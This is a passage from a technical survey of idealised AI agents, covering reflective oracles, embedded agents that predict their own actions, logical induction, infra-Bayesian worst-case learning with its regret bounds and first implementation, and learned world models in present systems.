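Only the last row is consistent. In that row the program prints 1 with probability exactly ½, so the third rule lets the oracle answer at random. An oracle that had to give definite answers could not answer this question correctly. The question doesn't arise for Alan Turing's oracles because each covers only machines less powerful than the ones that can call it. Covering those machines takes a stronger oracle, and so on without end. A reflective oracle doesn't need this hierarchy because it covers machines that can call that same oracle.

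A program can use the oracle to find another program's probabilities without running it. If the other program prints 1 with probability 0.7, the oracle answers yes when asked whether that probability is above ½, no for ¾ and yes for ⅝. Ten such questions narrow the probability to a range about 0.001 wide.

The first proof that reflective oracles exist didn't show how to construct one, but Leike and colleagues describe a procedure for doing so. It lists all possible questions. At stage $k$, it looks for answers to the first $k$ questions, rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$, that are consistent when every program runs for at most $k$ steps. It then moves on to $k+1$, and goes back to change earlier answers if it can't extend them. The answers eventually settle, but nobody can tell when they have. Theorists call such an oracle limit-computable. It can't solve the halting problem, because its random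 answers reveal too little information.

### A class that contains its own best agents

Leike and colleagues take as their model class all environments that a program with access to the oracle can compute. The Bayes mixture over this class is in the class too. To choose between two actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the agent considers a program that prints 1 with probability

$$\frac{1 + V(\alpha) - V(\beta)}{2}$$

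where $V$ is the best expected reward after each action, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than ½, and takes $\alpha$ if the answer is yes. If $\alpha$ is better, the probability is above ½ and the oracle has to answer yes; if $\beta$ is better, it has to answer no. If the actions are equally good, the oracle can give either answer, and neither choice loses anything. Such ties are the reason that no method can settle on AIXI's action in every case.

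The Bayes-optimal agent can therefore run on a machine with the oracle, and its model class includes worlds that contain other agents like it. This solves the grain of truth problem for a class that also includes every computable policy.

The players may still play badly if they don't know what game they are in. In one example, two players play matching pennies without knowing the game, or even that there is another player. The first repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two-thirds of the time. Each could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. But each has a dogmatic prior, under which it will probably get zero reward forever if it departs from its own pattern, so both patterns are Bayes-optimal.

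Thompson sampling, in which an agent acts on a randomly drawn model, avoids this outcome. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players use it, the probability that any given player is within $\varepsilon$ of its best response goes to 1. This holds in every computable game, including games the players don't know. But the players don't learn what would happen in situations they never reach, so they may respond badly if forced into one.

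*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) extends these results. The 2016 paper claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then followed for Bayesian players in known repeated games, but it did not construct the class of strategies that the theorem requires. The 2024 paper constructs that class and completes the proof. It also shows that players don't have to know that the other players are Bayesian, and it constructs limit-computable oracles for programs that print more than two symbols.

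They also explain why the earlier impossibility theorems don't apply. Their class violates Nachbar's third condition because it contains a randomised strategy that every deterministic strategy in the class eventually contradicts. Foster and Young's argument requires payoffs changed by arbitrary real numbers, but the class contains only countably many games. Within those games, the oracle can influence the players' beliefs through how it completes the probabilities of programs that never print anything. This freedom is enough to make the two choices in matching pennies exactly equal in value.

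The players can randomise because they all consult an oracle whose answers create the exact ties they need. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle. They suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind, but call this speculative. The theory solves the problem of self-reference but not the problem of size, because it gives the agents unlimited computing power.

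### Agents that predict their own actions

Even with a reflective oracle, an agent's models take its actions as input. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a version of AIXI that instead predicts its actions and percepts as a single sequence. According to Meulemans and colleagues, the agent's own behaviour is still outside its model class, because that behaviour is harder to compute than anything in the class. The agent fails to learn from some sequences that an adversary could construct.

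Meulemans and colleagues keep the idea of predicting actions and percepts together but use a different class. They call each model a universe, $\lambda$. It gives a probability for the agent's next action as well as for the next percept, so it describes the agent and its surroundings together. The agent's own action is now evidence about which universe it is in. If $\rho$ is the Bayes mixture of all universes, the weights change after each action as follows:

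$$w(\lambda \mid h_{<t} a_t) = w(\lambda \mid h_{<t}) \cdot \frac{\lambda(a_t \mid h_{<t})}{\rho(a_t \mid h_{<t})}$$

They change again in the usual way when the percept arrives.

This matters most when the world contains similar agents. Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. The agent gives equal weight to two possible universes, one in which both cooperate and one in which both defect. If it cooperates, only the first universe remains and it expects 3. If it defects, only the second remains and it expects 1, so it cooperates. An ordinary Bayesian agent that assigns its opponent a ½ probability of cooperating, regardless of its own action, expects 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it defects.

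The agents don't have to be identical for cooperation to be the better choice. If the other player makes the same choice with probability $q$, the expected payoff is $3q$ for cooperating and $5-4q$ for defecting, so cooperating is better when $q$ is above 5/7, or about 0.71. A prior that favours short programs makes similarity between agents likely from the start. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000, but describing two copies of the same agent takes only slightly more than 1,000.

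This way of choosing is called evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory counts only what an action brings about, so it recommends defecting against the copy, whose choice the agent can't influence. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential theory partly because it allows cooperation and partly because current prediction models estimate such conditional probabilities.

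The same reasoning can make an agent choose the worse action when the better one is evidence of something bad but doesn't cause it. Suppose a robot gives equal weight to two universes. In one, its battery is worn out, which lowers its utility by 2, and robots like it rest with probability 0.9. In the other, the battery is fine, and they rest with probability 0.1. Resting raises its utility by 0.5 in both. The evidential agent expects a utility of $-1.3$ if it rests and $-0.2$ if it doesn't, so it doesn't rest, although resting would leave it better off in either universe. Defenders of causal decision theory use similar cases to argue that an agent should ignore this kind of evidence.

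Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the mixture gives positive weight to the true universe, the agent's forecasts of its percepts and its own actions converge to the truth with probability 1. The proof applies Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, but the assumption is harder to meet here. The true universe contains the agent, and the agent's behaviour depends on its prior, so changing the prior can change which universe is true. Meulemans and colleagues meet the assumption by using either reflective oracles or a new construction, the reflective universal inductor, which is a predictor that the programs in its own class can consult. They also show that the behaviour of several such agents approaches a state in which each responds nearly optimally to its beliefs, including those about how similar the others are to it. Unlike a Nash equilibrium, this state can include cooperation between copies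 in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

### When the self-model is wrong

Meulemans and colleagues also describe agents that plan using forecasts of their own behaviour. The simplest version compares the actions available now and assumes it will later act as its self-model predicts, so it doesn't have to search every sequence of future actions. As it learns to predict its own improved choices, its plans improve too.

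But a wrong self-model can make this kind of planning fail. Suppose the agent has two steps left. It can pull a lever at each step for a reward of 0.6, or 1.2 in total. Or it can enter a room, which gives no reward, and then press one of two buttons, which give rewards of 2 and 0. If it entered, it would press the better button. But its self-model gives each button a probability of ½, so the agent expects a reward of only 1 from entering and pulls the lever instead. It never observes which button it would press, so it never corrects its self-model. Planning two steps ahead would solve this example, but the same mistake could occur if the choice of buttons came later.

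Meulemans and colleagues show that such agents approach fully optimal planning only under additional assumptions. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed a similar agent, Self-AIXI, which keeps separate beliefs about its policy and its environment. Their proof that it converges to AIXI assumes that its class of policies includes the one it actually follows. Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a class for which this is true. The proof also requires a technical condition on off-policy behaviour, and Wyeth and colleagues say nobody has shown that this condition holds for any combination of classes.

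A correct self-model can cause trouble too. In the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss, an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it keeps whatever it takes. It looks for a proof that if it takes the five, it gets a particular amount, and if it takes the ten, it gets less. If it finds such a proof, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

Let $P$ be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". If there were a proof of $P$, the agent would find it and take the five. The second half of $P$ would then be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. So a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, and the agent's logical system can prove this. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 then implies that the system can prove $P$. An agent that searches long enough finds the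 proof and takes the five.

A probabilistic agent has a similar problem. If it is certain that it won't take the ten, the expected reward from taking it is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues prevent this by requiring the mixture to give every history a positive probability, but the agent can still choose badly. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.999 to a universe in which it takes the five, and 0.001 to one in which a malfunction makes it grab the ten and destroy it. Taking the ten would then be evidence of a malfunction, with an expected reward of 0, so the agent takes the five. It predicted its own action almost exactly right, and it never learns what the ten would have been worth.

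### Uncertainty about what follows from one's beliefs

Unlike real agents, all of these idealised agents know every consequence of their models. A real agent may know how to calculate the digits of $\pi$ without being able to work out the digit at position $10^{100}$. If it has no shortcut, a probability of about 1/10 for each possible digit seems reasonable, but ordinary probability theory gives the true digit a probability of 1, because the digit follows from the definition of $\pi$. This kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty. It also affects ordinary learning, because Bayes' rule uses the probability each model gives to an observation, and a small agent may not be able to calculate that probability.

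Demski and Garrabrant explain why it doesn't work for an agent to treat mathematical facts like any other observations and update on each new proof. By a consequence of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computable probability distribution can agree with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. A computable prior therefore contains no correct hypothesis, and as the agent learns more true mathematics, its beliefs can swing wildly instead of settling.

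Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Logical Induction* (2016). Standard arguments for Bayesian beliefs require that nobody can offer the agent a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. No agent with limited computing power can meet this standard, because someone who has worked out more consequences can always exploit it. Garrabrant and colleagues consider only bettors whose strategies take little time to compute. They treat the agent's probabilities as market prices and require that no such bettor can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the agent kept giving a probability of 0.2 to the digit 7 in positions where it appears a tenth of the time, a simple strategy of betting against 7 would make money forever, so the agent must eventually correct its probabilities for such patterns, even when it can't calculate the individual digits.

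They found an algorithm that meets this requirement, but it is far too slow to use, and the requirement sets no limit on how long the probabilities take to become good. The requirement also covers only beliefs, not how an agent should choose its actions. Demski and Garrabrant call it an early attempt at a version of Solomonoff's theory that includes mathematical uncertainty.

An agent that can't simulate atoms also has to think in terms of larger things, such as tables and chairs. Its models at different levels of detail may contradict each other, and probability theory doesn't explain how to move between them. If the agent adopts a better model that doesn't contain the things its goal refers to, it has to decide what the goal now means.

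Limited computing also makes it harder for an agent to keep to its own plans. A Bayes-optimal agent plans for every possible history, so on Tuesday it does what it would have chosen on Monday for the same observations. An agent with less computing power may work out on Tuesday a consequence of something it already believed on Monday. It might then want to abandon its plan even though nothing unexpected has happened, and it could not have fully predicted this on Monday without working out the consequence then.

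## How can an agent decide without assuming that one of its models is true?

An agent that is too small to hold a true model of its world may still know some limits on what the world can do. For example, it might know that a machine breaks down in at most one step out of a hundred, without knowing the exact rate or whether it changes. The agent could then choose the policy with the best worst case across all the possibilities within those limits. Decision theorists call this rule maximin.

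### Planning against the worst model in a set

In 2005, Garud Iyengar and, in a separate paper, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui applied this rule to Markov decision processes. A robust decision process has a whole set $U(s,a)$ of possible next-state probabilities for each state and action, where an ordinary process has only one possibility. The value of a state is then

$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{P \in U(s,a)} \Big( R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s')\, V(s') \Big)$$

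This is the ordinary planning equation with a minimum added, which makes the planner behave as though an opponent chose the worst probabilities in the set after every action.

The machine described earlier gives a reward of 1 per step until it breaks, with a discount factor of 0.99. An agent whose only model put the risk of breaking at 0.5% per step for both the gentle and the hard setting had no reason to prefer either. If the agent instead knows that the risk per step is at most 0.5% in the gentle setting and at most 1% in the hard one, the worst-case values are 66.9 and 50.3, so it picks the gentle setting. It can then expect at least 66.9, even if the risk varies from step to step within those limits.

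Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent with a mentor also plans for the worst case in a set of models, but it selects the models that its posterior favours, whereas in a robust decision process the designer supplies the set. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that most research on learning in such processes also assumes that each set contains every distribution within some distance of a central one, and that the agent trains in the process made up of the central distributions, usually a simulation. The agent's models must then include the simulation. An agent that learns directly from the world has to find out which sets describe the world.

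### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Since 2020, Kosoy and Alexander Appel have been developing a theory for such agents, which they call infra-Bayesianism. The agent has a prior over hypotheses, as a Bayesian agent does, but each hypothesis is a set of environments. The theory builds on credal sets, which are convex sets of probability distributions that represent a single belief. (A convex set that contains two distributions also contains every weighted average of them.) For a single event, a credal set is a range of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) credit the term "credal set" to Isaac Levi and a general theory of such sets to Peter Walley. They also credit Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler with deriving the worst-case rule from natural axioms about preferences in 1989.

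Suppose one hypothesis is that lever B gives 1 at every odd-numbered step. It leaves the even-numbered steps open, so it is a set containing every environment where B gives 1 at the odd steps, including environments that no computer could simulate. Lever A still gives 0.6. Over ten steps, pulling B at the odd steps and A at the even ones earns 8.0, whatever B would have given at the even steps. Pulling B every time guarantees only 5.0. The set includes a lever B that alternates between 1 and 0, like the one that left the Bayesian agent with no beliefs, and 8.0 is the most any agent could earn in that case.

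If the hypotheses are the sets $\Psi_1, \Psi_2, \dots$ with prior weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$, the agent chooses the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_i w_i \min_{\nu \in \Psi_i} V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

Each hypothesis is a set of environments. The agent calculates the worst-case value within each set, then averages these values across hypotheses. If every set contains just one environment, the result is the value that a Bayesian agent calculates. Kosoy criticized Bayesian agents for being certain that the world is simple. An agent with larger sets doesn't need that certainty, because it only has to compute the property that defines each set.

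Filan asked Kosoy what the agent would lose by averaging over each set instead. She replied that any average brings the agent back to the Bayesian setting, where the guarantees cover only environments that match the prior. For example, the agent might treat lever B's even-numbered steps as fair coin flips when B actually gives a reward at a third of them. If the agent keeps the whole set, it gets at least the guaranteed reward wherever in the set the true environment lies. Tempering a posterior doesn't provide this guarantee, because it makes the agent less sure which model is best but still has it plan with a single average.

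### Updating without forgetting the other branches

Applying Bayes' rule to each member of a set, the obvious way to update the set on an observation, can make an agent abandon a good plan. Diffractor (Appel's pseudonym) and Vanessa give an example in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* with two possible environments. In both, the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". In COPY, it gets 1 if its answer matches the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads" if the coin lands heads, and 0.5 for either answer if the coin lands tails. The agent assigns no probabilities to the two environments, and it doesn't randomise.

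If the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. The choice is harder if the coin lands heads.

| Answer when the coin lands heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads", judged before the flip | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails", judged before the flip | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "Heads", judged after the flip by this branch alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
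| "Tails", judged after the flip by this branch alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Before the flip, the agent prefers to say "tails". After it sees heads, Bayes' rule leaves both environments unchanged, since both gave heads a probability of ½. The two answers now look equally good. If "heads" earned 0.01 in REVERSE HEADS instead of 0, the agent would switch to "heads", against its plan.

The plan was a hedge. COPY already pays well when the coin lands tails, so the agent should use the other branch to protect itself against REVERSE HEADS. To follow the plan, it has to remember what each environment would have paid in the branch that didn't happen. Infra-Bayesianism therefore attaches a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$ to each distribution $\mu$, and values a plan with total reward $f$ at

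$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$$

After an observation, the update removes the part of $\mu$ that the observation rules out, and adds $\lambda$ times the reward the agent would have expected from that part to the offset. After heads, COPY's offset is 0.5 and REVERSE HEADS's is 0.25. The agent values "heads" at 1.0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, and "tails" at 0.5 and 0.75. These values are the same as before the flip, so the agent still says "tails". A final step rescales all the values together, which doesn't change their order.

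With a single distribution, the offset adds the same constant to every option, so it can't affect the choice, and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. This is why a Bayesian agent can forget the branches it didn't reach. An infra-Bayesian agent must track what it would have earned there. In her interview with Filan, Kosoy credited Gilboa and Schmeidler, who had already considered an equivalent rule in different mathematical terms.

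### Betting against a predictor

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* compares the two kinds of agent in a betting game. The game has two yes-or-no questions, each with a ½ probability that the answer is yes. A predictor called Omega chooses which one to ask. The player can bet on yes, bet on no or decline. A correct bet wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1. Omega is good at predicting both the true answers and the player's bets.

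Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his bet doesn't influence the answer. He gives himself an even chance on either question and expects to win $0.5 \times 1.1 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.05$ per bet. But he would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time. In all other cases, Omega can ask one that he gets wrong, so his average result is

$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 1.1 - \tfrac{3}{4} \times 1 = -0.475$$

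Over a hundred rounds he expects to win 5 and loses 47.5 on average.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, also gives each answer a probability of ½, but her credal set leaves open how Omega chooses the question. For any pair of bets, the set contains a distribution in which Omega asks a question she would get wrong whenever such a question exists. The worst-case value of betting is therefore −0.475 and the value of declining is 0, so she declines.

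A better model of Omega would also protect Bob. An exact model would have to predict Bob's own bets, which raises the problem of an agent that contains a simulation of itself. But a much cruder model is enough here. Suppose Bob assumes only that his bets win at some fixed, unknown rate and estimates it with Laplace's rule. He bets only when his estimate after $k$ wins in $n$ bets, $(k+1)/(n+2)$, is above the break-even rate of 1/2.1, or about 0.476. This is equivalent to betting only while his total result is above −0.1, so he can never be more than 1.1 behind, whatever Omega does.

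This model treats the right answer as depending on Bob's bet, which is the strange causal structure that Gelb says escape requires. It works only because the stakes stay the same. Omega could let Bob win ten of his first twelve bets and then multiply the stakes by a hundred. Bob would be 9 ahead and very confident, and his next bet would lose 47.5 on average. He could add a model of that trick, but then he would need one for the next trick. Ingrid's set covers all such tricks without any model of Omega's strategy. She does need to know to leave Omega's choice open. If her set had contained only environments in which Omega chooses at random, she would have bet too.

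Betting by a coin flip that Omega can't predict would change the result for both players. The bet would be right half the time on either question and win 0.05 on average. Ingrid would prefer this to declining if she had such a coin. Bob sees no reason to use one, because he expects 0.05 from any bet. Diffractor and Vanessa deliberately do not assume that an agent has a source of randomness that the rest of its world can't read.

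Worst-case planning can also help an agent profit from a predictor. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only a closed box, or take both it and a second box that holds a thousand dollars. A predictor puts a million dollars in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to take both. In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy described a hypothesis under which either prediction is possible, but the agent gets infinite reward if the prediction is false. Since the predictor is never wrong, no observation contradicts this hypothesis. The worst case never involves infinite reward, so the agent plans as though the prediction will be right, takes only the closed box and gets the million.

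The method fails if the predictor's choice depends on what the agent would do in a situation that never occurs. Suppose the boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the first box only if it expects that the agent would take only that box if it saw it full. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, it leaves the first box empty. The agent then never sees the first box full, so nothing tests the prediction, and the worst case includes this mistake.

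### Bounds on what the agent loses

A learning agent needs to find out which of its hypotheses are true without losing too much reward along the way. In February 2023, the critical assessment *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* called the general guarantees available at the time "pretty weak". Appel and Kosoy have since proved stronger ones. In their setting, the agent chooses an action in each of $T$ rounds, and each hypothesis assigns a credal set of possible outcomes to every action. The environment may pick any distribution from the true hypothesis's set, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. Regret is

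$$T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T \,\right]$$

where $V^*$ is the highest reward per round that any action guarantees under the true hypothesis. In an ordinary bandit problem, with one distribution per action, this is the usual definition of regret.

The algorithm keeps an estimate of how the environment responds to each action. In every round it looks for a mix of actions that loses little under all the hypotheses that could nearly reproduce this estimate. The outcomes will help to rule out hypotheses that could not reproduce it. A vague hypothesis can reproduce a specific one, because its larger sets of outcomes contain those of the specific one, but a specific hypothesis can't reproduce a vague one. The algorithm's measure of distance between hypotheses therefore has to be asymmetric.

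One application is a robust decision process with $S$ states and $A$ actions that restarts after every $H$ steps. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret after $T$ episodes is at most of the order

$$H\sqrt{S^3 A T}$$

The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. With 64 times as many episodes, the new bound is 8 times as large and the earlier one is 16 times as large. Under both bounds, the average loss per episode shrinks toward zero as the number of episodes grows. The guaranteed reward is the same in every round regardless of the agent's earlier actions, so these results don't cover traps, which the 2023 assessment describes as an open problem for both theories.

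Appel and Kosoy's algorithm may take far too long to run, but Kosoy and Pathak found a special case that a learner can handle efficiently. Each action is a point in one ball and each outcome is a point in another. The balls may have many dimensions, and the reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the action and outcome. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that links the action to the average outcome. For example, the equations might fix the first coordinate of the average outcome and let the opponent choose the second.

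The learner keeps an ellipsoid of the combinations of actions and average outcomes it has reason to expect. It picks the action with the best worst case inside the ellipsoid and repeats it. When the average outcome falls too far outside, it enlarges the ellipsoid. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a fixed factor, so only a few are necessary. The learner ignores bad outcomes until it has evidence that they can happen, which makes it optimistic about which hypothesis is true, even though it assumes the worst about whatever a hypothesis leaves open.

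If the learner repeats each action for a fixed number of rounds, its regret grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$. Regret grows more slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, if the learner stops repeating an action as soon as the evidence against its estimate is strong enough. This is the best possible rate. Ignoring other factors, it reduces regret over a million rounds from 10,000 to 1,000. Kosoy and Pathak report that an AI system, GPT-6 Astra, found this improvement.

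Small changes make the problem intractable. If the possible outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions) instead of a ball, finding a good action is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. It is also NP-hard if the actions form a general shape with flat sides, or if the equations are slightly more complicated. In these cases, planning is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which planning is easy and learning is hard. These difficulties don't arise when the agent chooses from a short list of separate actions, because existing algorithms for adversarial bandits work in that case.

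### The first implementation

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues describe what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. Their program stores only the corners of each set, because the worst case always occurs at a corner. As a check, they gave it sets with a single member, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four problems with two levers.

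In another test, the chance of a reward could change at every step, but stayed between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first lever and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always pulled the second lever, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its regret is at most 0.3 per step compared with always pulling the better lever, while the regret of an agent that always pulls the first lever can reach 0.5. The Bayesian agents it was tested against were each certain of one extreme case, and some of them chose the first lever. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also pull the second.

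In another test, the agent faced a version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of 1 and 10 dollars and a fallible predictor. It took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and both boxes when it was below, which is optimal. The agent was given the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so the test involved no learning.

In the most informative experiment, agents chose between two levers, one of which might be a trap. One lever gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents didn't know which was which. In a "risky" world, the lever that gave rewards more often could also cause a loss of 1,000, with a 1% chance per pull judging by the reported results. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned probabilities to which lever gave rewards more often, but not to whether the world was risky.

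| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The Bayesian agents in the table chose whichever lever had the higher expected reward. Thompson sampling did about as badly with the wrong prior.

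These results are about a bad prior. They don't test what happens when the truth is missing from the models, because all the agents considered both safe and risky worlds. The Bayesian agent that did badly had given a weight of 1% to "risky", which was true 99% of the time. Once it knew which lever gave the higher reward, a weight above 4% would have made it avoid that lever. At that weight, the expected loss of 10 per pull in a risky world would have outweighed the extra 0.4. An ordinary Bayesian agent would have been just as cautious if its designer, unsure about the risk, had set the weight at 50%.

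The program handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems without lasting states, so it can't yet plan over several steps. Aryal and colleagues also note that its regret still grows in proportion to time.

### How good is the guarantee?

In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent lost about a hundred times as much as the Bayesian one. Its median regret was 39.6, the same as the loss from pulling the worse lever 99 times. In the problem with changing probabilities, it would have kept pulling the second lever even if the first had given a reward 70% of the time and the second 40%. Critics of worst-case choice object to this kind of caution.

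The agent with changing probabilities missed the better lever partly because it had only one hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy point out that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that an algorithm with low regret on all of them earns, in the long run, at least about as much as the best guarantee among the true ones. If the designers had added hypotheses in which each lever has a fixed probability, a good learner would have discovered that the first lever paid more and switched to it. An unavoidable danger doesn't make the agent overly cautious. If a hypothesis allows a meteorite to strike whatever the agent does, its worst case is equally bad for every policy, so the agent's other hypotheses determine the choice. But a hypothesis in which only untested actions lead to disaster can keep the agent from ever trying them, much as the dogmatic prior does.

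The agent is also measured against a weaker benchmark than the best policy for its environment. If lever B pays at every step, the best policy earns 10 in ten steps, while the hypothesis about odd-numbered steps guarantees only 8. An agent with no better hypothesis could earn 8 and have no regret by this measure. An agent can reach this weaker benchmark, and Appel and Kosoy defend it by citing a family of robust decision processes in which regret against the best action in hindsight grows exponentially with the length of an episode. Kosoy and Pathak add that in reinforcement learning, learners that assume nothing about the environment and try to match the best policy in some class usually need an impractical amount of data.

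The designer also has to choose the sets. If the second lever's chance of a reward could fall to 0.2, the guarantee of 0.4 would not hold. Very wide limits are safer but guarantee little, and the NP-hardness results mean that planning may be intractable even with well-chosen sets. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) proposes inferring credal sets from several training datasets, using the differences between the datasets to estimate how much the source of the data can vary. This replaces some of the designer's guesswork with evidence, though a new environment may differ from the old ones more than they differed from each other.

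Even these sets require a form of realizability, because the true environment must belong to at least one of them. Low regret inside a class of models does not guarantee low regret outside it. The 2023 assessment illustrates this with a learner whose models all treat observations as independent draws. In a version with simple numbers, one action has a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 1. The learner takes the action with loss 1 for as long as its observations alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, then switches permanently to the other. Under any of its models the pattern soon breaks, so its expected total loss is about 2. If the observations always alternate, it loses 1 at every step forever.

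A designer could make the assumption true by adding the hypothesis that anything can happen. This hypothesis covers every environment but guarantees nothing, so the agent also needs a true hypothesis that is specific enough to be useful. Such a hypothesis is easier to provide if it allows a margin of error. Suppose lever B has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to pay at each odd-numbered step. The hypothesis that it always pays at those steps is then false, and a single failure rules it out. The hypothesis that it pays at those steps with probability at least 0.99 is still true, and it guarantees an expected total of 7.95 over ten steps instead of 8.0.

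## Do present AI systems learn models and plan with them?

The first infra-Bayesian program handles problems that have two levers, and nobody can run AIXI. Engineers build the AI systems in wide use differently, by training large neural networks on data. Some of these systems have one part that predicts the consequences of actions and another that uses those predictions to plan. Language models, which now power chatbots and coding agents, have no such parts, so any model of the environment must be implicit in the network.

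Researchers use the term "world model" for several kinds of system. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictors of an environment's dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and networks that jointly predict observations and actions. A planner needs a model that predicts what would follow from each available action, and a video generator that ignores actions can't make those predictions.

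### Systems with an explicit model

The best-known planners of this kind are MuZero and the Dreamer series. MuZero searches ahead through a learned model before each move, and the model only has to predict what matters for value. Dreamer agents learn a model that predicts a compressed version of their observations, then train their policies on experience the model generates. Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft using only recordings of play.

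These agents plan with a learned model, but they don't keep a posterior over candidate environments. Each trains a single network and plans as though it were correct. A Dreamer agent can be uncertain about the current state, but it has only one model of how states change. The results about planning with one slightly wrong model therefore apply well to these systems. Those about the value of information apply less well, because an agent with only one model of lever B has no reason to test it.

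*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinductor, a system that comes closer to the theory. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent can't see the full state.) Pinductor has a language model write the agent's model as a computer program. Given a description of the task, a list of what a state consists of, and ten recorded runs, the language model proposes code for the initial state, how the state changes, and the resulting observations and rewards. Pinductor scores each program on how well it predicts the recorded observations, then sends the language model the worst errors and asks for a revision. The agent plans with the chosen program and updates its belief about the hidden state by Bayes' rule.

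The programs usually predict one exact observation, so a single wrong prediction would reduce a program's probability to zero, as happened with the agent whose lever alternated. Six and colleagues prevent this by also giving some probability to observations close to the predicted one.

Six and colleagues tested Pinductor on small grid worlds, block stacking and Minesweeper. It did about as well as an earlier method that could look up the hidden states after each episode, and it was competitive with DreamerV3 agents that had played 330 times as many episodes. It did worse with weaker language models, and when the researchers withheld meaningful information about the environment. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from what the language model had already learned, which served as a prior. Pinductor still plans with a single program rather than a mixture, drawing it at random from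 those that score close to the best.

### Why a trained predictor resembles a Bayes mixture

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Genewein and colleagues connect this training with Bayes' rule, citing Pedro Ortega and colleagues (2019) and Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024).

Suppose that a training set contains sequences from many sources, and that each source $\nu$ supplies a share $w(\nu)$ of them. The sequences carry no labels. A sequence $x$ drawn from the whole set then has the probability

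$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(x)$$

This is a Bayes mixture whose prior weights are the sources' shares of the data. If a network gives sequences the probabilities $q(x)$, its average log loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\left[-\ln q(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[-\ln \xi(x)\right] + D(\xi\,\|\,q)$$

Training can't change the first term on the right. The second term is the KL divergence of the network from the mixture, which is zero only if the two agree. A network with the lowest possible loss therefore makes the same forecasts as the Bayes mixture, although nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it and it stores no list of sources.

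For example, suppose half the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and half from a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. After one head, the ideal network gives another head a probability of 0.82. A Bayesian would get the same number by putting a weight of 0.9 on the first coin and 0.1 on the second. If only 1% of the training sequences came from the first coin, the probability of another head would be about 0.17. The network's forecasts change as it reads the flips, but its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed.

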